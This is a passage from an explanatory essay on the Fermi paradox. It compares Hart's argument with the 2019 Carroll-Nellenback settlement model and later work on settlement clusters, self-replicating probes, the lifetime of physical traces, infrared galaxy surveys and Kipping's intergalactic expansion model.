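The remaining excess came from clusters, where more settleable systems than usual happened to be within reach of one another. Once η reaches about 0.17, enough systems have a neighbour in range that pairs can often resettle each other. At about 0.4, the second-nearest neighbour is also in range on average, and groups of about ten systems can stay settled because a neighbour resettles any system whose settlement dies.

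Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues illustrate this with a run in which η was 0.1, which for a range of 10 light-years means that about 4 percent of systems were settleable. Settlements lasted 125,000 years, the encounter time was 318,000 years, and the effective launch time was about 210,000 years. The average settlement therefore had only 0.6 chances to found another, and the equation predicted extinction. Yet a significant number of systems survived in clusters surrounded by large unsettled regions.

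The equation fails here because it uses one average launch time, 210,000 years, for two very different groups of systems. About a third have another system in range, so a settlement there can launch as soon as it has built a probe, which took 1,250 years in this run. It could launch up to 100 times before dying. Settlements in the other systems wait 318,000 years on average, and most die first. Settlements are also more likely than a random sample of systems to have a neighbour close by, because the system that founded them is usually near, and perhaps others that have recently fallen empty are too.

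The ecological version of the equation has a similar weakness. North and Godfray explain that when sites are scattered at random, short-range migration lowers occupancy, because migrants tend to arrive at sites that are already taken. When sites are clumped, short-range migration can raise occupancy instead. The simulation produced more settlements than the equation predicted, even though its stars were scattered at random. The likely reason is that simulated settlers never send probes to occupied systems, so settled neighbours hinder them much less.

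In a separate run reported in the paper, a few clusters of some tens of systems persisted. The chance that a system had gone a million years without a settlement was about 89 percent. This figure is nearly the same for all systems as for only the empty ones, because so few of the 10,000 systems were settled. Under those conditions, it would take no special luck for Earth to be empty, provided that the Sun lay outside the clusters.

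These clusters partly answer the objection about matching rates, because they do not require T_s and T_l to be nearly equal. They do require the right density, since the excess appeared only for η between about 0.1 and 1. Because η depends on the cube of the probe range, slightly more than doubling the range moves η from one end of that interval to the other. The explanation therefore still needs a coincidence, but between the range of the probes and the spacing of settleable worlds rather than between lifetimes and launch times.

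How long clusters last is also uncertain. The run with 125,000-year settlement lifetimes covers twenty encounter times, or about six million years. This is 50 settlement lifetimes, but less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Most neighbouring stars drift out of range within a few hundred thousand years, so a typical cluster cannot keep the same members. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, clusters settle systems that pass through, and these can start new clusters if they meet suitable neighbours in time. The run is too short to establish that this renewal continues for billions of years.

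The same run began with about 100 settlements scattered through the box, so it does not test whether settlers from a single home world could have established clusters across the galaxy. The simulations of the front don't test this either, because their settlements never died.

### What counts as an empty system

Two simplifications in the steady-state equation affect what an "empty" system means, and they bias the result in opposite directions.

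The model counts a settlement as dead when it stops launching probes, even if people still live there. We would notice such people if they were on Earth, so some of the systems the model counts as empty are not empty in Hart's sense. Suppose settlements launch probes for a million years and their inhabitants then stay at home for another ten million. The equation would treat their systems as vacant for those ten million years. Settlements may launch probes for a much shorter time than they are inhabited, and Fact A depends on how long they are inhabited. The share of systems without inhabitants may therefore be smaller than 1 − X.

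The other simplification is that new settlers can occupy a system as soon as its previous settlement dies. Scharf's account of Pitcairn suggests why they might have to wait, since the island's Polynesian community seems to have died out partly because it had used up the resources there. If a world needs a recovery time T_r before anyone can settle it again, the settled fraction becomes (T_s − T_l)/(T_s + T_r), which is the formula for travel delays with recovery time in place of travel time. In the paper's example, a recovery time of one million years would lower X from 0.65 to 0.33. Clusters would be especially vulnerable, because they survive by resettling the same few systems soon after each settlement dies.

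## Where the two cases part, and the evidence on each point

Hart and the 2019 paper agree that settlers could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. They disagree about whether hardier settlements would replace short-lived ones, whether anyone passing would settle the Solar System, and whether we would notice if someone once had. Other galaxies offer a partial test, because the same process could have happened there.

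### Whether all settlements share the same limits

In the 2019 model, every settlement has the same lifetime and the same ships as its founder. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that real settlements would vary, and they expect the fastest expanders to dominate. They give this as a reason settlers would cross the galaxy sooner than calculated, but the fastest expanders could also fill the gaps behind the front.

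The steady-state equation implies that the settlements with the most launches in a lifetime displace the rest. In the paper's example, settlements last a million years, wait 346,000 years between launches and leave 35 percent of settleable systems empty, so each founds one successor on average. Suppose that one settlement and its successors each last two million years instead. Each gets 5.8 chances to launch, and at first about a third of them lead to an empty system, so it founds two successors on average. These settlements multiply until only 17 percent of settleable systems are empty. By then a million-year settlement founds half a successor on average, so the million-year settlements die out.

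Longer-range ships have a larger effect. Doubling the range to 20 light-years reduces the launch time in the example to about 11,000 years, and settlers then hold 99 percent of the settleable systems. Hardly any system stays empty for a million years.

The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors argued in 2021 that selection favours expansion in this way. Wright made a related point when he criticized Newman and Sagan, telling Quanta Magazine that no "iron-clad law of xenosociology" makes expanding species short-lived. By the same reasoning, no such law limits every lineage to a million years. Sandberg called the model "lovely" in Popular Science, but said it occupies "a fairly tight corner of possibility space." He thinks it more likely that life is very rare.

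One reply is that the limits may be physical. If no ship can support its passengers for more than ten light-years, selection cannot produce one that does. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate for a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5 percent of the speed of light. The ship would need 6,900 zettajoules, about six years' energy output from a civilization of 900 billion people across a planetary system. They call such numbers highly speculative, but needing that much energy would make launches rare for everyone.

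This reply works better for the range of ships than for the lifetime of settlements. The same paper suggests that natural catastrophes, such as large impacts and supervolcanoes, probably occur more than a million years apart. If so, the million-year lifetime in the example must result from something within the settlements themselves.

The model was meant to exclude motives, but its average settlement lifetime and its settleable fraction, f, both contain assumptions about them. A settlement can "die" if its culture permanently stops settling other stars, and f can leave out inhabited worlds for ethical reasons. The model still improves on solutions that commit the monocultural fallacy, because an average lifetime allows some settlements to keep launching long after others have stopped. But if the persistent settlements pass on their habits, the average will rise.

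### Whether settlers would want the Solar System

Hart assumed that any settlers who came within reach of the Solar System would settle it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Earth's life might make the planet unusable to settlers, which is the Aurora effect proper, or settlers might leave Earth alone because it is inhabited. The researchers suspect that people who expect settlers to take an inhabited planet are attributing to other species a human habit of confusing exploration with conquest. If the Solar System is not part of the settleable fraction f, every settleable system in the galaxy could be full and Fact A would still hold.

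An ethical rule is the weaker of these reasons, because everyone would have to obey it. In the paper's example, a settled system drifts to within ten light-years of the Sun about once every 700,000 years, or more than 6,000 times since the Earth formed. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) notes the objection that such a rule requires one culture to prevail across a galaxy that light takes many thousands of years to cross.

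Biological incompatibility requires no agreement, but it only keeps settlers off the Earth's surface. They could live elsewhere in the Solar System. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez point out that settlers who build habitats in orbit around a star don't need a habitable planet. For them, f would be close to 1.

Haqq-Misra and Fauchez explain our isolation differently. They accept that settlers would spread, but propose that they would choose stars less massive than the Sun because these last longer. The Sun is a G-dwarf, with a life of about 10 billion years. K-dwarfs, somewhat smaller, last 17 to 70 billion years and make up about 13 percent of stars, compared with 6 percent for G-dwarfs. Red M-dwarfs are far more common, at 73 percent, but their flares can harm life, and planets close enough to be warm tend to keep one side always facing the star. K-dwarfs would therefore suit settlers from a Sun-like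 star best.

Such settlers would have had time to reach all the K-dwarfs. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez calculate that settlers with a range of 1.7 light-years could do so in two billion years if they wait for stars to approach. To finish within two million years, the settlers would need a range of 53 light-years.

The proposal fits poorly with the short lifetimes in the 2019 model. A settlement that lasts a million years gains nothing from a star that will shine for another 50 billion years. A preference for long-lived stars makes sense for settlers who plan to stay for billions of years, but their systems would seldom become empty, so the explanation depends entirely on every group of settlers choosing such stars. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez also concede that an inhabited G-dwarf system might attract visitors who wanted to study its life.

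### Machines that need no habitable world

Such visitors could send machines. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that the 2019 paper and its predecessors describe settlement, whereas self-replicating machines would explore. The machines would need metals and minerals, which he expects in any system whose star has at least a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements, as most stars in the galaxy's disk do. Since these machines don't need a settleable world, he concludes that "the Fermi paradox stands." Kipping likewise considers the Aurora effect "plausibly muted for machine replication."

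The 2019 equations support them on this point. Suppose machines can use every system near the Sun, have a range of ten light-years, travel at 1 percent of the speed of light and take 100 years to build a copy. Even if each site works for only 10,000 years, the machines occupy about 90 percent of systems at any time.

However, somebody has to build the machines and let them keep copying themselves. To address the fear of runaway copies, Ellery proposes error correction and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often a human cell can divide. A cap would also restrict exploration. Crossing 100,000 light-years in ten-light-year steps takes at least 10,000 generations, so cautious builders would have to allow that many or accept that their machines would reach only part of the galaxy.

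If machines did come here, they might have left something behind. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) consider Hart's argument flawed because people have barely looked for such remains. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, sharp enough to show the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks. In preliminary studies, software has picked out the Apollo 15 site, but nobody has yet searched all the images systematically. Maps of other bodies are much coarser: 100 metres for most of Mars, 250 metres for Mercury, a kilometre for Venus and about ten kilometres for the moons of Uranus.

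Ellery suggests looking for chemical evidence as well. He considers the Moon a good place for visiting machines to manufacture parts, and thinks they could build nuclear reactors there from local materials. The reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Traces of asteroid mining would be harder to tell from the effects of natural processes.

One search has produced a disputed result. A photographic plate exposed at the Palomar Observatory in April 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite, shows nine points of light that are missing from plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues, who found the points, also reported that such flashes are scarcer in the Earth's shadow, as they would be if sunlight were glinting off objects in orbit. Vidal and colleagues report that other researchers attribute the points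 to flaws in the plates, and that a 2026 study by Watters and colleagues challenges the shadow result.

Hart's settlers would still be here in large numbers, and existing maps and telescopes make that very unlikely. But a broken probe a few metres across could lie unseen almost anywhere beyond the Moon. The absence of known artifacts is therefore much weaker evidence than the absence of settlers.

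### How long traces would last

If settlers came to Earth and died out, we might not know. Frank had already examined this possibility with Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), they asked whether we could detect an industrial civilization that existed on Earth millions of years before ours, without suggesting that one had existed. They named the idea after the intelligent reptiles in a 1970 episode of *Doctor Who*.

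Most direct evidence of a civilization eventually disappears. The oldest large area of land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny part of any older surface. Fossils are so rare that a species that had existed only as long as ours might leave none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from a civilization more than about four million years old.

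Chemical traces could last longer. Burning fossil fuels changes the ratio of carbon isotopes, but natural climate events change it in similar ways. Industry also adds metals, plastics and synthetic molecules to sediment on the sea floor, where our whole industrial age would appear as a layer a few centimetres thick. Nobody knows how long some of the synthetic materials survive.

Schmidt and Frank's estimate concerns a civilization like ours, which has been industrial for about 300 years. The settlements in the 2019 example last more than 3,000 times as long. Sea-floor sediment builds up by at most a few centimetres per thousand years, so the layer from a million-year settlement could be tens of metres thick. Such a layer should be easier to find, but Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilization must become more sustainable to last, and would then leave fainter traces.

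Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose their evidence horizon of one million years to suit the length of their simulations, not on the basis of this geology, and describe it as a lower limit. The choice matters because the chance that an empty system has been empty for a given time falls exponentially with that time. In their example, with f at 0.03, the chance falls from 0.15 at one million years to about 1 in 2,000 at four million and about 6 in a billion at ten million. Of some three billion settleable systems in the galaxy, about six would have been empty for ten million years.

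The model can fit a longer horizon if settleable worlds are rarer. With f at 0.003, the launch time rises to about 4.5 million years. The table shows the results at this value of f for a horizon of ten million years.

| Settleable fraction (f) | Settlement lifetime (T_s) | Settled fraction (X) | Chance that an empty system has been empty for ten million years | Share of all settleable systems empty that long |
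|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 million years | 0.65 | 0.000000006 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.003 | 10 million years | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.003 | 100 million years | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

The 0.12 in the last row again applies only to the few systems that are empty. Earth's isolation becomes unremarkable only if the lifetime and the launch time are both close to the horizon, however long the horizon is. Clusters of settlements might be another explanation, since Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect the wider range of outcomes that clusters produce to persist in longer simulations, but they have not run them.

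The horizon is probably also longer for the Solar System than for the Earth. As Vidal and colleagues point out, the Moon has no weather and almost no erosion. Settlers who lived on Earth for a million years would probably have gone to the Moon, and large equipment there could remain visible long after similar equipment on Earth had vanished. A systematic search of the lunar images would therefore test the idea of a forgotten settlement better than most searches on Earth.

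### What other galaxies show

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that Hart can infer an empty Milky Way from Fact A only if settlement is very efficient. If it is, settlers should have filled any other galaxy where technological life arose, and they might be detectable from here.

Astronomers have looked for settlers by the heat they would give off. Settlers who use starlight for energy must eventually release that energy, and structures at about room temperature would release it as mid-infrared radiation. A galaxy full of such structures would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. Wright and colleagues planned such a search using data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared, and expected it to reveal civilizations that used about a quarter of their galaxy's starlight.

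The search covered about 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve as more than points. *Sunscreen* (Lacki 2019) reports that the search found no galaxy in which settlers captured 85 percent or more of the starlight, and set weaker limits on galaxies where they captured less. Separate searches for galaxies that are unusually faint in visible light put the share of such galaxies below one in a thousand.

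Lacki also describes ways settlers could escape notice. The heat from their structures would have gone undetected if the structures were between about 10 and 100 degrees above absolute zero, or hotter than about 600. Settlers might also enclose only the fainter stars. At a given temperature, a structure's area must be proportional to its star's brightness, so enclosing the brightest stars, which supply most of a galaxy's light, would require enormous amounts of material. Lacki calculated that settlers could enclose every star no brighter than the Sun and change the galaxy's appearance only slightly.

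A galaxy like the one in the 2019 example would be even harder to detect. Settlers there occupy 65 percent of the 3 percent of systems that are settleable, or about 2 percent of all systems. Even if each settlement captured all the light of a typical star, the galaxy would lose about 2 percent of its starlight, far below what the surveys can measure. The survey results are evidence against galaxies full of settlers who use huge amounts of energy, but a sparsely settled galaxy would look the same as an empty one in these surveys.

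Kipping's June 2026 paper extends Hart's argument without relying on heat. It considers expansions that spread from galaxy to galaxy and leave each one unable to produce observers like us. He calls them infections, and self-replicating machines are one example. The calculation uses only the rate at which expansions start, their speed and the earliest time at which they could begin. In a universe that does not itself expand, the share of galaxies affected would be

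F = 1 − e^(−λT − πnλu³T⁴/3)

Here λ is the rate at which expansions start in each galaxy, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, u is the speed of the front and T is the time since the first expansion could have begun. The first term in the exponent counts expansions that start in the galaxy itself. The second counts those that arrive from elsewhere, and it grows as T⁴ because both the volume they could come from and the time in which they could start increase with T.

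Kipping then allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the fronts. If the fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is affected once about one galaxy in a million, or one star in 100 quadrillion, has started one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough. A tenfold increase in the starting rate raises the affected share of the universe from half to 99.9 percent.

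Anyone who accepts Hart's reasoning about the Milky Way and thinks such machines could also travel between galaxies must therefore suppose they are far rarer than Hart's argument required. Kipping regards this as a problem of fine-tuning. But his model assumes that an affected galaxy never recovers and that the front never meets a place it cannot use, and the 2019 paper rejects both assumptions. His model also needs much better ships. At the density he uses, galaxies lie roughly 15 million light-years apart, so the journey would take 150 million years at a tenth of the speed of light, and settlers who travel ten light-years at a time could not make it.

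Our own existence is also poor evidence about how much of the universe is affected. Observers like us can arise only in galaxies that no expansion has reached, so we would find ourselves in one even if expansions had reached nearly all the others. Kipping considers a rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. If observers arise in proportion to the rate at which expansions start, their number is greatest when about 63 percent of the universe is affected, because a lower rate produces fewer civilizations and a higher rate leaves fewer places for them to arise. Other rules of anthropic reasoning give different answers, and Kipping acknowledges that there is no settled theory for choosing between them.
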